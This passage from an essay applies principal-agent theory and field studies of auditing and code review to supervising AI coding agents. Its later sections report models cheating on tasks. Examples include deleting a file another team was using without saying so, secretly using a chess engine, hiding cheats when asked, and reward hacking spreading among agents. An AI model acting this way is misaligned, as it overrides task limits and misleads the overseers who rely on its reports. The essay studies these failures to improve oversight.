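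Ouchi calls the third kind of control a clan. Its members have absorbed the organisation's values so thoroughly that their superiors can do without much auditing. Professions work in a similar way. A hospital can't measure each doctor's contribution precisely, so medical training lasts for years and teaches values as well as skills. Which control is possible depends on whether managers can measure results and whether they understand how the work produces them:

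| | Managers understand the process | Managers don't fully understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Moon landing: watch the work or measure results | Fashion boutique: measure results |
| Results are hard to measure | Tin-can factory: watch the work | Research laboratory: rely on shared values |

Some programming tasks have clear results, such as making a page load in under a second. Whether a design will still be easy to change in five years is harder to measure, like the output of a research laboratory, and companies have relied heavily on programmers' professional norms for such work. Ouchi also warns that clans can't cope with high turnover or very mixed membership. A team that switches to a new model every few months replaces all its coding agents each time.

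Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain what norms contribute when instructions are incomplete. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for each box it carries across a room, and the room has no obstacles during training. If a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A person paid per box will walk around the vase even if her contract doesn't mention it. Law and custom have in effect added a term to her contract, because she expects that breaking the vase could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a feeling of shame.

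That term depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured patients, nobody may care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the people who need the equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore argue that an AI system will need the ability people have to predict what a community would condemn, and some reason to avoid doing it, rather than a fixed list of values. They think fines and lost business are hard to apply to an AI system, but guilt may have a counterpart, since a designer could make the system count predicted disapproval as a loss.

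In a software project, the vase might be a permission check that slows the download of the past-orders spreadsheet. An engineer who asks for a faster download doesn't add that customers must still see only their own purchases. Every competent colleague would know that. If a coding agent doesn't, the engineer has to state it in the task, write a test for it or notice the missing check herself.

Kolt argues that this kind of oversight becomes harder as AI systems improve. They may work too fast and in too many copies for people to follow, and they can reach decisions in ways that nobody can interpret. Kolt also cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who point out a circularity in asking people to monitor systems designed to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they carry the same risks, and monitoring identifies problems without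 penalising or preventing them. That last limitation is less serious in software, because a team can require review before a merge, and a reviewer who identifies a bad change can then prevent it from reaching users.

### Does agency theory apply to AI at all?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people too readily assume AI is a special case. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described how delegating to ever more capable AI systems could end in catastrophe. Research on principals and subordinates has found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, and subordinates who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. It has not found that cleverer subordinates are more dangerous, other things being equal. Most models already assume a perfectly rational subordinate,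 and the principal's losses are usually modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubts the child would do better with stupid ones. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different needs to argue for it.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reply that the existing models can't settle the matter. The models' results often depend on small details, so a finding about one situation may not hold in another. Despite an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the subordinate. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the subordinate, that courts enforce contracts, and that the subordinate works for pay. Carlier and Davidson consider the last assumption the least serious, because computing time or another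 resource that an AI system cared about could replace the wage in a model.

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that Hanson's case depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI systems from abusing their position. Hanson, commenting on Carlier and Davidson's article, replies that one could dismiss any theory by pointing to its assumptions. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) agrees with Hanson that principal-agent theory is useful but is less reassuring about AI. It cites evidence that AI systems can acquire their own goals and pursue them covertly, and argues that economists already have concepts for such behaviour.

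This debate is about catastrophe, but it also helps show which models apply to code review. Only some of the difficulties Hanson lists apply to coding agents. Their reasoning is often hidden from the reviewer and many copies can make the same mistake, but a team can replace any of them immediately. Carlier and Davidson's point about unknown actions applies to everyday review, since a reviewer looks for the faults she can imagine. Their point about pay undermines the deterrence formula and the bonus schemes. It weakens models of a reviewer's limited time, such as Garicano's, much less, because those don't require the subordinate to want money.

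### Norms that coding agents already follow

Coding agents have some grasp of professional norms because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including code, style guides, reviewers' comments and arguments about what good programmers do. A capable coding agent that builds the order download will often require customers to log in, guard against malicious input and copy the naming style of nearby files, even if the task mentions none of this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing in 2019 about systems that follow a reward designed for a particular job, whereas a model trained on so much human text can usually predict that a reviewer would object to a missing permission check.

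Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask that a model both predict an objection and give it enough weight when breaking the norm would make a task easier to complete. A person might describe a norm correctly in an interview and then ignore it under pressure, and so might a coding agent. Its answers to questions about good practice are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on a task.

Teams can also write their norms down. Many projects keep a file of instructions that every coding agent reads at the start of a session, such as which libraries to use and which files to leave alone. This is closer to Ouchi's bureaucracy than to a clan. Ouchi describes an organisation that writes a fairly small set of rules for 90% of events and leaves superiors to decide the other 10%. He also contrasts an accounting system, which a newcomer can consult immediately, with the traditions of the US Senate, which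 a new senator takes years to discover. A coding agent without memory of earlier sessions is always a newcomer. It may infer some traditions from the existing code, but it can't know what the team decided over lunch unless someone writes it down. Every copy of the agent can then use the written decision, and so can the next model, so turnover does less harm than it would to a clan.

Some norms can be checked automatically, for example by a linter, a program that looks for forbidden patterns in code. Suppose 6 of a day's 120 pull requests break a rule that a linter can recognise. A reviewer who reads a random 12 will find 0.6 of them on average, whereas the linter will find all 6. Because the linter checks every pull request, the team doesn't need to deter anyone from breaking the rule. Crawshaw's team relies partly on automation of this kind, and coding agents make the checks much easier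 to build.

The remaining norms call for judgment. Suppose a project's instructions forbid changing the format in which the shop sends data to its partners, and a coding agent finds a security flaw that it can fix only by changing that format. Customers stay at risk if the agent obeys the rule and doesn't mention the flaw, but the partners' systems may fail if it changes the format without telling anyone. A conscientious employee would stop and tell someone about the conflict.

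## Studies of supervision among people

Checking can improve work in two ways. The subordinate may take more care because he fears being caught, or the supervisor may learn something from the check and act on it. With people, both usually happen together. Fear of being caught doesn't affect a coding agent, so an engineer's checks can improve the work only through what she learns and acts on. Several field experiments on human subordinates come close to separating the two effects.

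### Village roads and the threat of an audit

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 for the work, and an elected team bought the materials and hired the labourers. The team could steal by inflating the quantities on receipts, or by billing for villagers who had worked for nothing. A village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 villages, in subdistricts chosen at random, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

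To measure theft without relying on the auditors, engineers dug ten small pits in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand and gravel is lost even when everyone is honest, so Olken had four short test roads built to measure the loss.

In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages with it. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points, with estimates ranging from roughly five to nine depending on the statistical method.

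The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits. Some villages had also been audited during construction, but the effect there was not significantly different. The improvement therefore seems to have come from expecting an audit rather than from corrections by the auditors. A coding agent lacks this response to expected review, so if a team read all of an agent's changes only after release, its promise to read them would protect nobody in the meantime.

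Olken doesn't think governments need to audit every project. In *Crushing Corruption* (Conner, 2007), a short article about the experiment, he suggests that a prominent letter announcing a 20% chance of an audit would already make people more accountable. The equivalent for a coding agent would be a line in its instructions saying that an expert will check a fifth of its changes. This might help, because a model trained on human writing may write more carefully when its instructions mention an expert reader. But the benefit would come from the wording, so the team would get the same benefit even if it never checked any changes.

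### Why certain audits did not end the theft

According to the deterrence formula, the penalty needed to deter theft is 25 times the gain if the chance of being caught is 4%, but only equal to the gain if being caught is certain. Yet almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that knew they would be audited.

One reason is that an audit can find problems without proving theft. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural. In 38% of villages the team had not followed the rules for inviting bids, and in 17% it lacked receipts. Such findings are embarrassing, but village officials were rarely prosecuted. Losing office may have been the punishment that mattered. Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing in audited villages where the village head faced an election within two years.

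The auditors also rated each village's paperwork and the physical state of its road. Each standard deviation of improvement in the paperwork score was associated with about 5.5 percentage points less missing money. The road score had no clear relationship with missing money. A road can look sound and still contain less rock than the village paid for.

This result depends on evidence rather than fear, so it also applies to coding agents. A team can compare its reviewers' past findings with the faults that later turned up in use, and learn which parts of a review predict trouble. It may find that the answer to a routine question, such as whether anyone ran the program on real data, predicts faults much better than a reviewer's overall impression of the code.

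Audits also shifted some of the misconduct to hiring, which the auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely, compared with an average of 30% for all households surveyed. Olken leans towards favouritism as the explanation, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid jobs, though the officials may have wanted workers they could trust. An engineer reviewing code for her employer could respond to audits similarly, by taking care over whatever the company records about her reviews and rushing the rest.

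Olken also tried having villagers do the monitoring. In some villages, the researchers sent out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where the project team accounted for its spending. Attendance rose by about 15 people, or 40%, but total missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points, while missing materials hardly changed.

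This is probably because a labourer can claim the money if he finds that the team billed for work he wasn't paid for. Everyone shares the benefit of thicker gravel, so each villager can leave that problem to the others. Engineers who jointly review coding agents' work are also tempted to leave problems to each other. If five people are responsible for a pull request, each may check only the part that could break their own code, leaving nobody to check whether the change makes sense as a whole.

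### Employees who ignore monitoring and employees who resent it

The deterrence formula assumes that every employee cheats whenever they would gain from it. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, tested this in telephone call centres. The employees asked people for donations and earned more if they reported more pledges, so they could gain by inventing pledges. Their employer called back some of the supposed donors, and the experiment varied how much monitoring the employees experienced.

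Many of the employees behaved as the formula predicts and cheated more when they had less to fear, but many others didn't react to the change. How an employee responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them in general.

A coding agent would also not react if its supervisor checked less, but for a different reason. The call-centre employees who ignored the change were presumably honest anyway, so their employer could safely watch them less. The coding agent would keep producing faults at the same rate as before. A team that halves its checking and sees no decline in the agent's work has learned only that this rate is stable, and it may still be too high.

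The experiment applies more directly to the engineers who review the code. Some will read carefully even if nobody looks at their reviews, some won't, and a company can't easily tell in advance which are which. The company also has a reason to treat them decently that is unrelated to the penalties it can impose.

Control can make people do less. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes a laboratory game in which a subordinate had 120 points and decided how many to give to a principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the subordinate decided, the principal could require a small minimum. When that minimum was 10 points, subordinates gave an average of 17.5 points if the principal imposed it and 23 if the principal left them free to choose.

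Most subordinates gave less when the principal controlled them by setting a minimum, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. The minimum still made people who would have given almost nothing give more, so whether control benefited the principal depended on how strict it was. A game between strangers for small sums is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a workplace, where people expect some rules and may not take them personally.

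People may do worse work under a control because they resent it, but nothing suggests that coding agents do. Blocking an agent's network access or requiring it to pass more tests may slow it down or stop it from finding something it needs, but whoever adds the control doesn't have to worry about resentment, as a manager of people would. The engineers who review the agent's work can still take offence. If a company requires at least one comment on every pull request to prove that somebody read it, some reviewers who used to write five may write one.

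### Auditors whom the polluter used to pay

Inspectors also need supervision. In Olken's experiment, some villages received anonymous comment forms with invitations to meetings. The forms reduced missing spending only where schools distributed all of them. Where village leaders helped distribute the forms, they could give them mainly to their supporters.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studies a similar problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there must have an environmental audit every year, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. As in Tirole's model, the supervisor gains by covering for the subordinate, because an auditor who reports high pollution may lose the client. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit cost around 40,000 at a textile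 plant, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years and changed the rules for about half of them, chosen at random. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants by lottery, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

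Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated readings at plants in both groups:

| | Usual rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit when repeated | 56% | 62% |
| Share of auditors' "within the limit" reports that were false | 34% | 8% |

The last row assumes that auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty. The new rules cut by about 80% the share of all readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations under the new ones, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution and had been choosing not to report it accurately. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up.

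Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes as a single package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. For example, repeated readings would do less good if plants could still hire a lenient auditor, and higher pay alone would leave auditors free to take side payments. The bonus for accuracy started a year later, so its effect can be partly separated from the rest. Reported pollution jumped then under the new rules but not under the old ones, which suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time.

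AI review can suffer from a conflict of interest because people choose and sell the reviewer. A team under pressure to release quickly has a reason to choose a reviewer that raises few objections, or to switch off the warnings that delay the most merges. A vendor that wants the team to renew its subscription has a reason to provide such a reviewer. Because these incentives act on people, the remedy from Gujarat should work here too. Someone who isn't responsible for the team's release dates could choose the AI reviewer, set its thresholds and pay for it.

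In Gujarat, repeating auditors' readings showed how accurate they were and also made the auditors more careful. There is some evidence that an auditor who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate even at plants under the old rules. Rechecking an AI reviewer's work would only provide information about its errors. An engineer who rechecks a fifth of its approvals can still find out which kinds of fault it misses, and then change its instructions or replace it.

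Auditors' reports can also show suspicious patterns. Under the usual rules, 73% of the auditors' readings for particulate matter (the dust and soot that leave a plant's chimney) lay between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the repeated readings. The cluster alone would not have proved that auditors were lying, because plants might have spent just enough on filters to stay within the limit, but the repeated readings ruled out that explanation.

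A software team that requires human approval for changes above a certain size or estimated risk could look for a cluster just below the threshold. The cluster might come from an engineer who splits up her work to avoid review, or from a coding agent instructed to favour changes that merge quickly. Rereading a few of those changes would show whether their risk scores are too low.

### Airline supervisors and chief executives

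These experiments varied how closely people were watched, but not how many subordinates each supervisor had. In *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* (2001), Jody Hoffer Gittell compared the groups that prepare aircraft for departure at nine airport sites of four US airlines. These groups include gate staff, baggage handlers, cleaners and others whose jobs depend on one another and must be done quickly. Gittell found that groups whose supervisors had fewer subordinates performed better because their members coordinated better.

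At American Airlines, supervisors had little contact with individual workers and few chances to watch the work or coach anyone, and the company relied largely on performance measures instead. Southwest Airlines gave each supervisor far fewer workers to oversee. Garicano's formula counts only the questions that workers bring, but Southwest's supervisors were also useful because they could notice problems themselves or help two groups work together.

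Part of this could carry over to coding agents. An engineer who knows what several agents are working on can notice that two of them are about to change the same function in incompatible ways. She can also use the project's written instructions to coach them. But the trust and mutual respect that good supervisors build among airline workers have no obvious equivalent among coding agents. If much of the benefit came from those, a narrow span would help coding agents less.

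Chief executives with many direct reports seem to use their time differently, not just give each subordinate less of it. *Span of Control and Span of Attention* (Bandiera, Prat, Sadun and Wulf, 2014) combined data on how many executives reported to the heads of 65 companies with detailed records of how those heads spent their time. Those with larger teams spent more time inside the company, especially in planned meetings with many participants from different departments, and didn't have more time to themselves or for people outside the company.

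In such a meeting, a finance director can object to the marketing director's plan before the chief executive has to. An engineer with many coding agents could try something similar by reviewing related changes together, or by having one agent check the others' plans for conflicts. But directors know things about their own departments that their colleagues don't, while copies of the same model with access to the same files may each have little information that the others lack.

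Neither study gives a number of subordinates that would suit every supervisor. Both compare spans that companies had chosen for their own reasons. Southwest's supervisors may have done well partly because of how the airline hired and treated its staff, and a chief executive may have a large team because the company is complicated. A baggage handler and a finance director also need different amounts of attention, as do a coding agent that corrects spelling in a manual and one that changes how a shop charges its customers.

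### Code review when people wrote the code

Research on code review gives more direct evidence of how much a person can check. In the 1970s Michael Fagan introduced at IBM formal inspections in which a small group met to go through a program. By the 2000s many teams had replaced the meeting with a colleague who read the change on a screen and left comments.

Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) reports on about 2,500 code reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when the change was large or when they read quickly. Cohen recommended reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, at less than about 500 lines an hour. His company sold the review software that Cisco used. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, and some reviewers may have read quickly because the code was simple and had few defects.

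In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), Kemerer and Paulk used records from a training course in which programmers reviewed their own work and logged every defect, including those that turned up later. Programmers who read at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code. Faster reading was less effective, even after allowing for differences in programmers' ability.

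The limit on reading speed comes from the reader, so it should also apply to code written by a coding agent. The reviewer in the earlier examples has 360 minutes a day, so at 200 lines an hour she can read 1,200 lines a day. The effect on her span depends on the size of the changes.

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes code review at Google using interviews, a survey and the records of nine million reviewed changes. Changes were small, with a median of 24 lines modified, and most had only one reviewer. A typical developer reviewed about four changes a week and spent around three hours doing so. Half of all changes completed the whole review process in less than four hours.

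The reviewer who can read 1,200 lines a day could review 50 changes of Google's median size, 24 lines, but only 3 changes of 400 lines. Her 15 coding agents submit 120 pull requests a day. Even at 24 lines each, these would total 2,880 lines and take her more than 14 hours to read. Small changes would help her a great deal, but she still couldn't read them all. She can easily keep changes small by instructing the agents to do so and having the repository reject any that exceed the limit.

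Google's practice also depended on having authors who could learn from review. Review there began largely as a way to make developers write code that others could understand, and teaching remained one of its main purposes. A reviewer who explained a mistake to a new colleague could expect to see it less often, but a coding agent keeps such a lesson only if someone adds it to the project's instructions. Time spent reviewing an agent may therefore improve only the code, whereas the three hours a week that Google's developers spent on review also made their colleagues better programmers.

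Reviewers also relied on authors for information. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird found that developers at Microsoft mainly hoped review would find defects, but only about one in seven of the comments they examined was about a defect. Many more suggested improvements to the code. The hardest part of a review was understanding the change and the reason for it, and a reviewer who didn't understand could ask the author.

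At Cisco, some programmers added explanatory notes to their changes before review, and reviewers found fewer defects in those changes. Cohen thought the programmers had noticed their own mistakes while explaining the code. The notes could also have persuaded reviewers that faulty code was correct, as happened with the AI reviewers that endorsed the bug in Selenium. When a coding agent writes the notes, a team can test these two possibilities by hiding the notes from some reviewers and seeing whether those reviewers find more defects.

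The share of defects that these reviewers found is less likely than their reading speed to apply to code written by agents. Kemerer and Paulk's figure comes from mistakes that programmers made and later recognised as their own. A coding agent makes fewer obvious slips, such as a misspelled variable or a missing bracket, and a larger share of its defects may be in code that looks right but does the wrong thing. Someone who reads 200 lines of its code in an hour may therefore find fewer than half of the defects.

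## Controlled tests of reviewers and coding agents

Unlike Microsoft's reviewers, an engineer who reviews a coding agent's pull request usually can't question the author, so she depends on the code and any accompanying report. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) tested whether more explicit instructions lead coding agents to submit work that is easier to review.

### Asking coding agents for evidence

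A delegation contract, as Schmalbach uses the term, sets out the task, what the coding agent may do, what it must hand back and how someone will judge the result. The contracts in the experiment listed the files and commands the coding agent could use and the evidence its report had to contain, such as a reason for each changed file, the test results and any known limitations. For comparison, other coding agents received an ordinary request, written as a competent colleague might write it, with the same facts about the task.

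The coding agents ran on two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5. They did ten small tasks, such as fixing a bug or correcting the documentation, in a program of about 600 lines. The pilot had 64 runs, including 30 pairs in which only the instructions differed. Hidden tests and other automatic checks showed whether the work was correct. Three AI reviewers, all Sonnet 4.6, then rated each change and its report without knowing which instructions the coding agent had received.

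| | Ordinary request | Delegation contract |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with correct work | 100% | 100% |
| Rating of the evidence (5 is best) | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Rating of ambiguity (1 is best) | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Reports with a reason for each changed file | 7% | 93% |
| Reports that state known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Reviews that accept the change outright | 86% | 93% |
| Average time per run | 33 seconds | 45 seconds |

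The evidence rating rose in 22 of the 30 pairs and fell in none. The difference in acceptance could be due to chance. Coding agents mostly supplied only what the instructions required. None of the 60 paired runs produced a list of remaining risks, but all four runs with a template that required one did. An engineer can therefore get a more useful report by adding a few lines to the project's instructions.

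The design partly explains the higher rating, because the contract demanded evidence and the reviewers then scored evidence. The 30 pairs also came from only ten tasks. The main weakness is that every change was correct, so the pilot can't show whether contracts help reviewers catch bad ones. A fuller report might help a reviewer notice a fault, or it might persuade her that faulty code is sound, as a comment and a description did with the bug in Selenium. One incident favours the first possibility: a coding agent reported repairing four failing tests when only two had been failing, and two of the three reviewers noticed.

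### Making faults easier to find

Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, gave a reviewer faulty code. Claude Opus 4.6 inserted 11 faults that Winninger had specified into a Python program of about 500 lines. None of them made the program's own tests fail. The reviewer was Gemma 4 e4b, an AI model small enough to run on a personal computer, and the program was too long for it to review effectively all at once.

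The program had two versions that behaved identically before the faults were added. The unconstrained version was ordinary Python, with the project's rules in one central document. In the constrained version, strict automatic checks limited how the code could be written, and each rule appeared next to the code it governed. In half of the tests, the reviewer could also use a 200-line documentation tool that summarises part of the code and the rules that apply to it.

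| Program | Documentation tool | Faults found | Recall (share of faults found) | Precision (share of warnings that were right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No | 6 of 11 | 54.5% | 100% |
| Unconstrained | Yes | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 100% |
| Constrained | No | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| Constrained | Yes | 10 of 11 | 90.9% | 95.7% |

With constraints alone, about one warning in nine was false. Winninger suggests the reviewer raised too many objections when it had rules to apply but no efficient way to check them.

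In Aghion and Tirole's model, code that is easier to check lowers the principal's cost of becoming informed. In the earlier numerical example with congruence at 0.99, halving that cost would double the principal's chance of being informed about a proposal, from about 11% to 22%. A better coding agent would lower that chance, so making code easier to review is one of the few improvements that would lead a rational reviewer to check more.

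The experiment is too small to establish the size of the effect. The best and worst conditions differ by four faults, and if each of those were a coin flip, all four would favour the same condition one time in eight. The constrained version also differed in two ways, the strict checks and having the rules close at hand, and the second may have mattered more.

The reviewing procedure also made a large difference. In the main experiment, the reviewer examined one function at a time and asked a separate question on each pass, such as whether the function did what its description promised. In an earlier trial with a single pass, the reviewer found 4 of 8 faults with the constraints and the tool, and 5 of 8 with neither. A team could adopt the narrower questions without rewriting any code, although a more capable reviewer might benefit less from them.

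*More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies how AI reviewers handle 90 plausible but wrong changes. The study itself relied on AI work that people only partly checked. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, also computed the statistics and drafted the paper. Each of the three authors checked 30 of the changes, but nobody checked how the models had classified the reviews for one of the research questions.

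### What people understand of code they accept

Neither experiment had human reviewers. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used a coding agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject each edit. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026.

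The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory. Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

The students with the coding agent finished the first task sooner and met more of its requirements than those with the chatbot, but they did much worse on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When they had to extend the page, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, because their weaker understanding offset most of the advantage of starting from better code. Among students whose first version was equally good, those who had used the chatbot did better on the extension.

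Students who knew more about web programming built better pages when they used the chatbot. With the coding agent, novices built pages as good as the experts' but understood them less. A manager who sees only the code an engineer merges therefore can't tell whether the engineer understands it.

Students' understanding of their code varied with how they reviewed the agent's edits. Those who sometimes accepted edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 66% for those who accepted everything with one click and 62% for those who typed their next request, which accepted the edits automatically. Only seven students ever went file by file. They already knew more about web programming, yet still scored below the chatbot group's average. Students also understood their code better when the main file was shorter and had fewer comments. The result for file length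 fits Cohen's advice to keep reviews small, but all of these comparisons are exploratory because only 27 students used the coding agent.

Students who used the coding agent recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent. When asked what they would like to use for a new task, students in the chatbot group rated a coding agent 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7. One student rarely reviewed the edits despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Warning engineers that they may lose touch with the code will probably do little if they already know this and value the time saved more.

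The study is limited as evidence about professional review for two reasons. Nobody told the students that they would have to answer questions or extend the page, so they had less reason to study the code than an engineer who will maintain it for years. Nobody asked them to find faults either. People who don't understand a change are less able to reject it for good reason, but the experiment didn't measure how many bad changes they let through.

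### Reviewing for months instead of an afternoon

An experiment of about two hours also can't show whether the loss of understanding accumulates. An engineer who reviews the same codebase every day might gradually learn it from the changes she reads. Or each change she doesn't understand might make the next one harder to judge, as in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's simulation of a superior whose questions get worse as she loses information.

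Short tests also contain far more faults than reviewers normally see. Winninger's program had about one every 45 lines. A person who reads good code for days without finding anything is likely to pay less attention, whereas an AI reviewer doesn't get bored. Short tests therefore predict AI reviewers' later performance better than people's. Human and AI reviewers also do different work. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) compared comments on real changes and found that more than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments concerned improvements or defects, while people also asked questions to understand the code and passed on knowledge.

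A test with realistic faults would have to be large. Reliably distinguishing reviewers who find 80% of faults from reviewers who find 60% takes about 80 faults in each group. If 5% of changes are faulty, each group has to review 1,600 changes. One person would need nearly eight years to do that at the pace of the Google developers described earlier, about four reviews a week, so a researcher would need many reviewers or a company's records. A slow decline can be detected only in records that cover a long period. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports such a decline, with human comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted changes falling to 36% of their early 2024 level by June 2026.

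### How often models cheat

How much review a coding agent needs also depends on its behavior. The delegation models represent that behavior with a single level of congruence, but tests of cheating suggest that one number is not enough to describe it.

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the model should respect. In one scenario, a model had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this.

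OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, but with so few scenarios its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, though the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too wide to be explained by the small number of scenarios.

If cheating were the only way a model's choices differed from the principal's, congruence would be 0.992 for the best model and 0.372 for the worst. In the earlier example, the principal would investigate about 11% of the first model's proposals and 67% of the second's. A model's maker does not reliably predict how often it cheats, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. Congruence is lower than these figures imply where a model misunderstands the task, and higher where the task offers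 no obvious shortcut.

An average over scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens, so a breakdown by type of task is more useful to a reviewer than a precise average. Suppose a model cheats in 4% of runs. It might cheat at random, or every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. If it cheats at random and the principal in the example investigates 13.6% of all its proposals, about 3 in 100 tasks still end with an unwanted change. If it cheats in only one scenario and she knows which kind of task that is, she investigates all of those proposals and a tenth of the rest. That is also 13.6% overall, but no unwanted change passes.

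Instructions can also change the rate. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra had to show its own ability at chess but had access to a chess program. The model used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed this. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that called for the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five games. The test was small and involved chess rather than coding, but it shows that an apparently fixed preference may partly be an interpretation of an ambiguous instruction. An engineer can correct such an interpretation by adding a sentence to the instructions, but only if she anticipates the ambiguity.

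Cheating is also hard to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. An AI monitor reads the record of each run and may miss some cases, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable, and builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one. A team could do the same in a test repository before trusting a new model.

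Asking the coding agent about its work is no substitute for reviewing it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the institute's tests on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A model that hides a shortcut is even less like Aghion and Tirole's candid subordinate than one that merely guesses.

### Cheating that spreads

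Coding agents that share a project can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 AI agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94% cheated.

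Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent further cheating. Most of the AI agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also carried over to new work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

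A reviewer who catches a cheat and closes the pull request may therefore not have stopped the cheat from spreading, if other coding agents can still read it. She can delete it from the material they see, or keep parallel attempts at a task separate until she has chosen one. Spot checks also become less informative. Even if a sample of 100 changes contains no cheating, one agent may later find a shortcut, and the rate of cheating may soon rise for all of them at once.

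### Naming one coding agent to look after the whole

A team of coding agents can do harm even when none of the agents cheats. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single coding agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model.

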